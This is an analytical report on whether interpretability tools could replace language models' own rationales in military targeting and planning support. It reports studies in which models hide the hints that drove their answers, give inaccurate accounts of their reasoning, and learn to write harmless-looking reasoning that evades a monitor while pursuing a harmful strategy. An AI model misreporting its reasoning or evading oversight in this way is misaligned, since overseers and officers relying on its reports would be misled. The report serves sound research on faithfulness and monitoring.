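# Whether interpretability tools could replace self-generated rationales in military decision support

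## How language models advise commanders, and two ways to check their reasons

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions for a person, who then decides. Armed forces have long used such software to forecast weather, match weapons to targets or model a campaign. Newer systems include large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a user asks a language model why it recommends something, the answer it writes is a self-generated rationale. The term also covers any visible chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

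A rationale can convince its reader (plausibility) without matching what produced the recommendation (faithfulness). Interpretability tools instead draw conclusions about a model from its internal computations or from how its output depends on its inputs. No published study appears to test directly whether these tools could replace rationales in a headquarters, so an answer has to come from theory, experiments on models and on people, laboratory audits and official documents.

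### What the software does in a headquarters

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision support as software that informs a human decision, for example by mapping enemy forces, planning a resupply or forecasting unrest for a commander. The definition excludes software that steers a missile in its last seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of decision support software: it takes in data of many kinds, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares a common picture, and exchanges data with older military systems. For example, an artillery officer at corps level might get a list of likely threats with the units best placed to engage them, while a logistics planner might get a list of the units closest to running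 out of ammunition.

The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It puts many intelligence feeds on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user can then compare available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. Officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that more than 100,000 people use Maven and that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about one every four minutes.

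Much of this needs no language model, since vision models find the vehicles and a separate algorithm ranks the strike options. By CSIS's description, language models appear to add the ability to ask questions in plain English and to find patterns across thousands of detections. A former technology chief for Maven said they also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. The Arms Control Association reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can also use Maven with Anthropic's Claude model to generate target lists by category and rank them by strategic importance. These accounts deserve some caution. CSIS relied partly on Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents, and one demonstration, from 2023, showed planned capabilities in a made-up scenario. After a dispute over permitted uses, the Pentagon ordered its vendors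 to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it in Maven.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a second system, Agent Network. Its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) said in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The announcement lists leading AI companies among the partners, so the network very likely uses language models, but it does not identify the model or describe what explanation, if any, comes with an option. The Pentagon has since rebranded the office in charge, and Vincent (2026) reported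 in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want it to tell the public more.

COA-GPT, an Army research platform that generates and compares plans, is the clearest case of a language model advising on courses of action. Planners can sketch on a shared map to show their intent. The Army says it aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) places COA-GPT in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The Army has described a testbed there but has not yet reported whether the plans were any good.

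Officials insist that a person makes the decision in all of these systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in Iran, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Chatham House noted in *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) that he confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" but named none. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the software has already shaped the choice by the time a person gets involved. A ranked list determines which buildings an officer looks at first and which the officer never sees.

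Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, discussing its report *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes AI targeting as a chain of several algorithms in which the flaws of each carry over to the next. This limits what the language model's explanation can cover. If a vision model has labelled a school bus as a troop carrier, the language model may give a faithful account of how it used that label even though the label is wrong.

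### From text to numbers and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer recalculates the list for each token, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it, so the numbers for "post" are different after "command" than after "fence". These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

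During training, the model acquires the rules by which the numbers change. Programmers don't write these rules, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model’s developers".

A language model produces its rationale by the same procedure as its recommendation. It generates "recommend listing this building" token by token, and then generates "because the intercept mentions a commander" token by token. No separate component records the first computation for use in the second. The model can draw on activations from the earlier text while writing its reasons, so a rationale may carry real information about how the recommendation arose, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will. Training favours text that resembles what people write or that people rate highly, and a good justification can meet both criteria whether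 or not it describes how the model reached its recommendation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts fabricated justifications among the ways language models can mislead military users.

A chain of thought is somewhat more likely to be faithful than a rationale written after the answer. The model takes its reasoning text as input when it writes the recommendation, so the reasoning can help cause the recommendation. But a chain of thought can be incomplete, because activations may carry information that the model writes down only later or never. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a harmless example. While a Claude model was completing a rhyming couplet, a tool that translates activations into words indicated the planned rhyme, "rabbit", before the model reached the end of the line.

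### An invented case: the command post

In an invented example, an assistant built on a language model receives four reports about a building in a contested town: a radio intercept, drone video, an informant's statement and an old map. It recommends listing the building as an enemy command post. Its rationale cites the intercept, in which a speaker gives orders, and the video, which shows vehicles coming and going at night. The rationale does not mention the informant's statement or the map. Listing the building does not order a strike, but other staff will rely on the entry, and few of them will reread the four reports.

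The assistant could have reached its recommendation in several ways. The intercept and the video may have produced it, in which case the rationale is faithful. Or the recommendation may have come mostly from the old map, which marks the building as an army headquarters, so that the assistant would have recommended the listing even without the video. The rationale would then be plausible but unfaithful.

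Neither history establishes whether the building is a command post. An out-of-date map doesn't rule out a headquarters there, and an entirely faithful rationale could rest on an intercept that was a deception. Faithfulness concerns how the model reached its recommendation, and an officer needs to know that mainly to decide what to check.

One way to check is to compare what the model wrote with the evidence. An officer listens to the intercept and watches the video. This takes little effort, needs no access to the model, and catches many errors. If the speaker in the intercept names a different street, for example, the recommendation is doubtful whatever the model computed. The officer learns whether the stated reasons are good. But if both sources support the rationale, nothing in it gives the officer a reason to check the map.

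The other way is to inspect how the model arrived at the recommendation. Interpretability tools of three kinds could bear on the command post:

- An attribution method estimates how much each input, or each internal part of the model, contributed to the output. In its simplest form, a tester deletes one report at a time and reruns the assistant. If the recommendation survives the loss of the video but not of the map, the rationale has left out something important.
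- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. A probe might read whether the model's activations mark the map as outdated, assuming that somebody thought of that property beforehand and collected examples of it.
- An activation verbaliser is a language model that researchers train to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic's couplet tool contains one. On the command post it might produce a phrase about a headquarters on an old map.

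The verbaliser belongs partly to both approaches, because its output is also text from a language model. It can confabulate, which means stating something false fluently and with no sign of doubt. Anthropic reports that its own tool sometimes invents details that were not in the text. An officer who read a verbaliser's description instead of the rationale would still be reading a machine-written account, though from a model trained for a different purpose.

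### Three jobs for an explanation

People want explanations from a decision-support system for different purposes, at different times and under different time limits. A method that takes an expert two days may suit an accident inquiry but be useless to an officer with five minutes. What it would mean for interpretability tools to replace self-generated rationales therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

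The first job is to help the operator who receives a recommendation decide whether to act on it, reject it or pass it on. The Brennan Center notes that commanders and weapons operators should verify AI-generated targets independently, but may become too willing to defer. Witnesses before Congress warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An interpretability tool would replace the rationale if operators saw its finding instead of the model's written reasons and still caught at least as many bad recommendations, without rejecting more good ones or running out of time. It would supplement the rationale if the reasons stayed on the screen and the tool added, for example, a warning that the map had strongly influenced the recommendation. An easily overlooked drawback of replacement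 is that operators also use the rationale to see which reports to open, so a system without one would have to supply those pointers in some other way.

Assurance staff, the testers and reviewers who judge a system as a whole, decide whether to approve it before fielding. They care more about whether the assistant generally relies on outdated maps, and whether it tells its users when it does, than about its advice on one building. They can build test cases with known answers and spend weeks on them. An interpretability tool would replace rationales in this job if reviewers could reach a sound verdict by inspecting the model with the tool and testing the system's behaviour, giving no weight to what the model writes about itself. It would supplement rationales if reviewers used them as leads and used the tool to confirm or refute them.

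Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require the systems it buys to produce faithful, human-readable reasoning traces. To enforce that requirement, it would need some way to test whether the traces are faithful, which cannot be established from the traces alone. So even a policy that relies on rationales would still have a use for attribution methods and other tools, to check the vendor's compliance.

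Assurance staff also investigate afterwards, but they start from a single event and whatever records survive. Suppose that forces struck the invented command post and found a clinic. If the system had saved the model version and the exact text the model received and wrote, investigators could run that text through the same version again, closely reproduce the activations and test what the map had contributed. A tool would replace the rationale if investigators could establish what drove the recommendation this way without any stored reasons from the model. It would supplement the rationale if they used it to test the stored reasons, much as they would test a staff member's account.

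Both versions depend on records, and real inquiries may not have them. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US government said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* (Tech Policy Press). Agents may make this harder. A defence intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is already a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

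## Arguments about what looking inside a model could prove

The main argument for inspecting a model is that an internal reading is a measurement, whereas a rationale is testimony. The model writes its own rationale, but separate software calculates a probe's reading. The simplest probes multiply each number in an activation by a weight, which researchers set beforehand from labelled examples, and add up the results. A high total counts as a yes. If researchers take the reading before the model starts writing its rationale, the wording of the rationale cannot affect it.

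A probe's measurement can still be wrong, and it depends on the model more than the comparison with testimony suggests. The activations come from the same four reports as the recommendation, so if the radio intercept was a deception, it also affected the activations that the probe measures. The result also depends on which training examples people choose. If every outdated map in those examples came from one archive, the probe may respond to the archive's name. Developers can also make the probe unreliable by training the model against it. If they adjust the model until the probe stops firing, they may have removed the fault or moved it to a part of the activations that the probe misses.

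Activation verbalisers are even less independent. As Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a verbaliser may start from the same base model as the model it describes, and so share its background assumptions. A phrase like "headquarters on an old map" could come from the verbaliser's general knowledge of war reporting and have little to do with the activation.

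### What a transcript already settles

Denamganaï also asks when reading a model's internals could work better than carefully reading the transcript, and separates three kinds of truth. The first concerns the input, such as whether one of the four reports is a ten-year-old map. The second concerns what a particular activation contains, such as whether it represents the map as out of date. The third concerns the model's whole computation, including what the model plans and whether the map changed its recommendation.

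A definition makes the argument precise. Let π stand for one run of a model: its weights (the learned numbers that define it), its input and its computation. Let A(π) be the set of all statements true of that run. A monitor sees only some part of the run, X. When it observes x, it can settle only the statements that hold in every run that would have looked the same:

A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }

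Two different models could receive the four reports and write identical recommendations and rationales, even though one relied on the map and the other on the video. A reader could not tell from the transcripts which model relied on which report. A monitor that also has access to the activations might be able to. Extra evidence can only narrow the set of runs that fit, so this monitor can answer every question that the transcript answers, and any advantage must come from questions that the transcript leaves open. A probe that reads only the activations may do worse than a transcript reader, because activations need not carry every detail of the input.

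For the command post, the argument sorts the officer's questions like this:

| Question | Can the transcript settle it? | Can tests on the model settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the map ten years old? | Yes, if the map carries a date | They add nothing |
| Do the activations mark the map as outdated? | No | Perhaps, with a good probe |
| Would the assistant have recommended the listing without the map? | No | Yes, by rerunning it without the map |
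| Is the building a command post today? | No | No |

The definition covers what a monitor could work out with unlimited skill and time, but an officer has little of either. If the officer never opens the map, a warning about its age may help a great deal, even though the date was in the transcript. Denamganaï similarly concedes that a reader with limited computing power might get more from a description of an activation than from the activation itself. The limit matters more for assurance staff, who can spend weeks on the transcripts. It suggests saving internal tools for the two middle rows of the table.

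Unfortunately, a tool's answers to some of the questions in those rows are hard to check, because researchers have no answer key for what an activation contains. This difficulty bears on what alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Denamganaï's way around it is to create the internal state deliberately. Researchers could add a chosen pattern to a model's activations while leaving the transcript unchanged, so that the same text could accompany two different internal states. Someone reading only the transcript could then only guess which state the model was in, so a monitor that did better than chance would have to be using information from inside the model. The researchers would still need separate evidence that they had created the state they intended.

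Verbalisers have a further weakness that comes from their training. A natural language autoencoder, the type of tool Anthropic built, pairs a verbaliser with a second model that tries to rebuild the original activation from the verbaliser's description. Training rewards the pair when the angle between the original and rebuilt activations is small, with no separate reward for descriptions that rule out false alternatives. "An old map shows an army headquarters" and "an old map shows an army hospital" differ by one word and may lead to nearly the same rebuilt activation, so training does little to make the verbaliser get that word right. Denamganaï conjectures that such a tool can identify which activation it is describing but barely distinguish true accounts of that activation from false ones. An experiment on one released tool fits the conjecture.

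### How much an independent check adds

A hypothetical example shows why independence matters. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 700 are sound. An officer who knows nothing else should give each one a 70% chance of being sound. Because a model that writes well can defend both sound and unsound recommendations, good-looking rationales accompany 95% of the sound ones and 85% of the unsound ones, or 665 and 255 respectively. Seeing a good-looking rationale should therefore raise the officer's confidence from 70% to about 72% (665 out of 920).

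An independent check that passes 80% of sound recommendations and 20% of unsound ones would pass 532 of the 665 sound recommendations and 51 of the 255 unsound ones. About 91% of the recommendations that have a good rationale and pass the check (532 of 583) would then be sound.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds. The officer starts at 7 to 3, multiplies by 95/85 (about 1.12) for the rationale and by 80/20 (4) for the check, and arrives at about 10.4 to 1. On these figures, the check alone would bring the officer to 90%, about one percentage point lower than with both. But the check also fails 133 sound recommendations that had good rationales. A recommendation that fails it still has a 39% chance of being sound, so failure justifies closer review but not automatic rejection.

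*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) suggests a way to test the assumption that rationales discriminate poorly. The paper concerns language models that explain human decisions, but its reasoning also applies to a model that explains its own recommendations. It argues that predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it and explaining it are separate achievements, and that success at the first two is weak evidence of the third. Wang's test is whether a lesser system would pass the same evaluation. In the command post, the lesser system could be a second model that sees the four reports and the finished recommendation and then makes up reasons. If officers rate those reasons as highly as the assistant's own, their ratings measure good writing and don't show that the assistant's reasons match what produced the recommendation.

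The jump to 91% also depends on the assumption that, among unsound recommendations, those with a good rationale are no more likely than the rest to pass the check. A false report can make this assumption fail. Suppose the speaker in the intercept was reading from a script to mislead eavesdroppers, and the assistant processed the intercept as genuine. The rationale cites the intercept, a deletion test confirms that the recommendation depends on it, and a probe finds no sign of doubt about it in the activations. Everything inside the model looks as it would in a sound case, so the unsound recommendation passes as often as a sound one, 80% of the time. If all 255 unsound recommendations have this fault, 204 of them pass, and the officer's confidence stays at 72%. If half of them have it, confidence reaches 81%. To detect the deception, the officer needs evidence from outside the model, such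 as a second sensor or a call to the unit that recorded the intercept.

### Causes and justifications

Even a perfect check on the model would show only what caused a recommendation, but a commander must decide whether acting on it is justified. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* uses the computer scientist William Swartout's definition of a justification as something that shows a system's actions are reasonable by the principles of the field it works in.

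In targeting, many of those principles are legal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits attacks on an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the advantage. Suppose engineers could trace every number in the assistant from the four reports to the last word of its answer. They would know exactly how far the intercept had raised the probability of the words "command post", but not who was in the building that day, whether a clinic occupied the ground floor, or what a strike would achieve.

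Conversely, if the old map drove the recommendation, a rationale based on the intercept and the video is unfaithful, but it may still be a good argument about the building. The rationale proposes a justification that somebody can test. None of the interpretability tools, such as attribution scores, which contain no argument, can replace it for that purpose.

The causes of a recommendation still matter indirectly to whether it is justified. If a tool shows that the model would not have made the recommendation without the intercept, the commander knows that the legal justification has to depend on the intercept and can send someone to confirm it.

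### Trusting performance

Some officers would judge models by results during operations instead of asking for explanations. Perry (2026), a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, notes in *Trust but Verify* that human officers aren't transparent either. A company commander may credit terrain and doctrine for a manoeuvre that came from intuition, fatigue and fear. Commanders trust lieutenants who have performed well without examining what happened in their brains, and Perry would likewise trust a model that behaves consistently and ethically, within acceptable margins of error. Stopping to question its reasoning in the middle of a fight could be fatal. The argument is stronger if staff also check the model's sources, because that can catch the scripted intercept, which an internal check would miss.

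This goes against much official opinion. Wood (2024) notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as a relevant factor in developing and using military AI systems.

A test record supplies only a base rate. It is the source of the 70% in the worked example, but it doesn't show the officer whether today's recommendation is one of the 700 or one of the 300. The rate also holds only for conditions like those of the test. An assistant that relies on maps will do well in every trial with current maps and badly in a town where the front has moved, and reviewers who saw only the scores would have no warning. A commander can draw on long experience of how people go wrong when judging a lieutenant's advice, but not when judging the assistant's. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the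 Black* raises the legal questions of whether test results are a sufficient basis for "explaining" outcomes, and whether the law can accept an attack process if nobody can determine reliably enough that it complies with proportionality.

Perry concedes much of this. The paper calls for transparency in training, testing and after-action review, and compares it to a fighter jet's flight recorder. It gives the example of Operation Eagle Claw, the failed American mission of 1980, whose review needed a credible record of decisions. So Perry objects to explanations for operators during combat, but the paper's reasoning still gives assurance staff good reason to inspect the model. Transparency is hard to measure, though. Perry's scoring scheme weights transparency and accountability at 1.3 each, on a scale from 0.8 to 1.5, but the benchmark data used to compare models included no measure of either.

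### Building systems that people can read

Another response is to build systems whose reasoning people can follow, instead of trying to explain opaque models. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) programme to do this. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), industry usually adds specialised reasoning components to a language model or something similar, which gives weak assurance. CLARA is meant to integrate machine learning tightly with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules.

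In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), equates assurance with "verifiability with strong explainability". Software would prove each answer automatically, and a user with no training in logic could follow the proof down to a single line. For the command post, a rule might allow a listing only if two current sources of different types place a commander in the building. The system would have to cite the rule and the two facts that satisfy it. Such a proof could not be unfaithful in the way a rationale can, because the derivation produces the answer. Grosof's evidence from practice is a 2015 pilot on banking regulation, in which a rule-based system worked about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual method and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms.

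Rules are harder to apply to targeting than to banking, first because the facts are harder to establish. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. One of Grosof's examples is a built-in rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus. A vision model would probably have to supply the premise "This is a school bus." If that model mislabels the bus, the rule never applies, and the system can produce a valid proof that the strike is allowed. Grosof cites DeepProbLog, a method that trains a neural network and a set of probabilistic rules together. For instance, a network might estimate which digit an image shows, while the rules calculate with the estimates. A reader can follow the rules, but how the network classifies the image remains as opaque as before.

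Grosof acknowledges that machine learning applies broadly but is error-prone and hard to explain, while automated reasoning applies narrowly and slows down as its rules grow more expressive. CLARA therefore requires full verifiability with an error rate no worse than that of the best existing systems. It is unclear whether any team can achieve this with informants' statements and radio chatter. DARPA (2026) expected to start the programme on June 22, 2026. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* gives the first phase as 15 months and the maximum award as $2 million per project, so the phase would end in about September 2027. CLARA would replace much or all of the language model, so it offers little to a headquarters that already has one and wants to know whether to believe its reasons.

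### Accepting advice that nobody can explain

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, go further than Perry and argue that the best advice may be the hardest to explain. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant cut loose from his supply lines to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster, but the city fell. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts at first thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Hill and Blair expect that the more original a military AI's plan is, the less a commander will understand it at the time. They think explanations written afterwards would be comforting but false. In their view, a commander who rejects whatever seems baffling risks losing to an enemy who doesn't, and if the plans really are better, rejecting them also leads to avoidable deaths.

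One proposal is to base trust in a plan on agreement between AI systems instead of on explanations. Artillery units fire only when separately calculated solutions match within a tolerance. Similarly, several AI systems from different developers would work on the same problem, and people would trust a plan if the systems converged on it. If the systems diverged, a person would investigate why.

The two examples are persuasive largely because we know how they turned out. Sherman knew Grant and trusted him, and a game of Go ends with a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of results. Wars produce few results, and people argue about those for decades. Agreement between systems is also weaker evidence than it appears unless their errors are independent, an assumption that failed in the worked example. Systems from different companies may have learned from much the same text, and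 they may well choose the same wrong building if they all receive the scripted intercept.

The proposal also works against its own purpose. Independent systems are unlikely to converge on a plan as unorthodox as Grant's. If they disagreed, the plan would go to a human reviewer, who by Hill and Blair's own account can't follow the reasoning, and who would probably side with Sherman.

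## Experiments on whether models' stated reasons match what drove their answers

Hill and Blair expect explanations written after a decision to be comforting but false. Researchers have been testing such claims since 2023. They can't compare a model's stated reasons with its true ones, because no record of the true ones exists. Instead, they can plant a cause for the answer and check whether the rationale mentions it, damage the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or test whether the stated reasons help a reader predict the model's next answer. Nearly all of this work uses exam questions or small classification tasks, because testers can run thousands of them.

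### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the tester asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale should mention it. For the command post, a tester could add a line saying that a colonel already believes the building is a headquarters. If the assistant recommends the listing only when that line is there, its rationale should mention the colonel's belief.

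Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often followed the pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' stated reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

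Anthropic's 2025 hint study tested six kinds of hint on models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Further training made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026) repeated the design in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of judging:

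| What the hint says about the wrong option | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a three-model panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
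| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor's row shows how much the result depends on the definition used. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can write that a professor favours option B and then argue for B on other grounds, which would alert an officer to the professor's view but not to its influence on the answer. Hints that carry social pressure scored lowest under the stricter judge, and such pressure is common in a headquarters.

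These percentages can vary between studies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double its result in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. If a hint had no effect, omitting it does not make the rationale unfaithful.

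By a cruder keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time on average, and in their final answers about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one answer and didn't ask for reasons. Either way, a decision-support product that displays only the answer would hide most of the mentions.

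### Cutting and altering the reasoning

A model's activations can also determine its answer before it writes a rationale, so that the rationale has no effect on the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a large model write out its reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

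The stated reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

In another version, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. One problem stated that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, which makes 7.2% of the whole population. The second model changed 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. It had chosen 7.2% before the change, so its answer to that problem depended on the written reasoning.

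Lanham and colleagues also tried replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, which brought no gain in accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference. For that model, the benefit of reasoning didn't come from extra computing time alone or from information encoded in the phrasing. Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which models learned to benefit from meaningless filler.

One likely explanation for the gap between science and algebra is that the model needed its reasoning more for algebra. Reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%, but it scored 96% on the easiest science test with or without reasoning. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most of the tasks. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same tests across languages, and its results fit this explanation. On knowledge questions, faithfulness scores were higher in languages with less training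 text when the researchers added mistakes to the reasoning or reworded it. This pattern was weaker or absent in other versions of the test.

If models rely on their reasoning when they need it to reach an answer, the assistant's reasoning is most likely to have shaped its recommendation on hard cases. When the assistant can easily classify a building, its reasoning may have had no effect.

Deleting text is an imprecise test, however. The altered reasoning may differ so much from the training data that the model behaves erratically, and then a changed answer shows little. A model may also have several internal routes to the same answer, so its answer may stay the same even when the tester deletes a sentence that had mattered. The test also can't detect omissions. The assistant's recommendation could depend equally on its sentence about the intercept and on the map it never mentions.

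### The case against reading reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues draw these results together and set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter, so replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the steps, and the text must disclose all the critical causes, though not every internal calculation. The reasoning should also meet the standards of its field, but they relax this requirement because a model may really have reasoned badly.

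A careful reader can spot some cases where a model's stated reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have corrected the error through computation that the text doesn't show. Other mismatches can't be seen in the text. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. They inspected its internals and found that it had also used memorised patterns for sums of about that size. Barez and colleagues think such gaps are likely to persist, because a language model carries out many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of text.

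They also used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers. Their conclusion is more moderate than their title. They want developers to verify reasoning before relying on it as an explanation, and to keep using it for communication and monitoring.

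Perry points out that human officers rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply to this objection that people in critical jobs are cross-examined against documents, that training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its reasoning, and that engineers can inspect a model's activations in ways that nobody can inspect a person's thoughts. The first reply is weak at the command post, where an officer can check the model's rationale against the four reports as he would a lieutenant's. The second is more serious. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers made a monitor of the reasoning text part of the training reward, and the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out the harmful strategy.

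### Predicting what the model will do next

The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a different idea of what an explanation is for. If a rationale reveals how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's decisions on similar cases.

They took records from seven public datasets and had 18 models make a yes-or-no judgment about each, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. For most datasets they then chose a second real record that differed from the first in one or two features, such as age and blood pressure. A separate model, the predictor, saw the first record, the answer to it and the second record, and guessed what the original model would answer on the second. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of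 the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them. The gain of about 9.6 points, out of a possible 27.5, gives a score of 35%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%, over 7,000 pairs of records.

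This is good evidence that rationales carry information about behaviour, but weaker evidence that the information comes from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The score for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost between 1.7 and 3 points. The substitutes therefore provided roughly 88% to 95% of the benefit. The rationales do badly on Wang's proposed check of whether a lesser system would pass the same evaluation, but they don't fail it completely, because models' own explanations kept a small, consistent advantage even when the outside model was stronger.

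About 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Moral dilemmas of this sort had the lowest score of any dataset, 6%, compared with 43% for the diabetes dataset, and for several smaller models the explanations made predictions worse. Decisions about proportionality are more like the dilemmas than the diabetes cases. But the car scenarios are artificial and may be a poor guide to how a model would explain its advice about a real building.

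### How both findings can hold

Suppose the assistant relies on the intercept, the video and the map, but its rationale names only the first two. Testers create 100 variations of the case, changing the intercept or the video in 90 and only the map in the other 10. A reader of the rationale could predict the assistant's answers well in the 90 but would get the other 10 wrong. The rationale would therefore earn a good average score, but it would fail a hint test aimed at the map every time.

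Hint tests count only cases in which a planted influence changed the model's answer. The prediction test averages over ordinary cases, with no planted influence and no obvious incentive for the model to misreport. So a rationale can be informative in general and still omit the one influence that matters. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

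An operator who treats the rationale as a fallible guide to the assistant's habits will probably be better off with it. But assurance staff who must establish whether the assistant relies on outdated maps need a test that targets maps, because a good average is little help in answering that question.

### Reasoning in military scenarios

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a headquarters setting. The benchmark contains 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. A model takes the role of a tactical commander and writes a course of action. A panel of three language models scores the plan against checklists that experts in military law helped design. One score, from 0 to 1, covers choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of friendly forces. Another is the percentage of legal tests that the plan passes.

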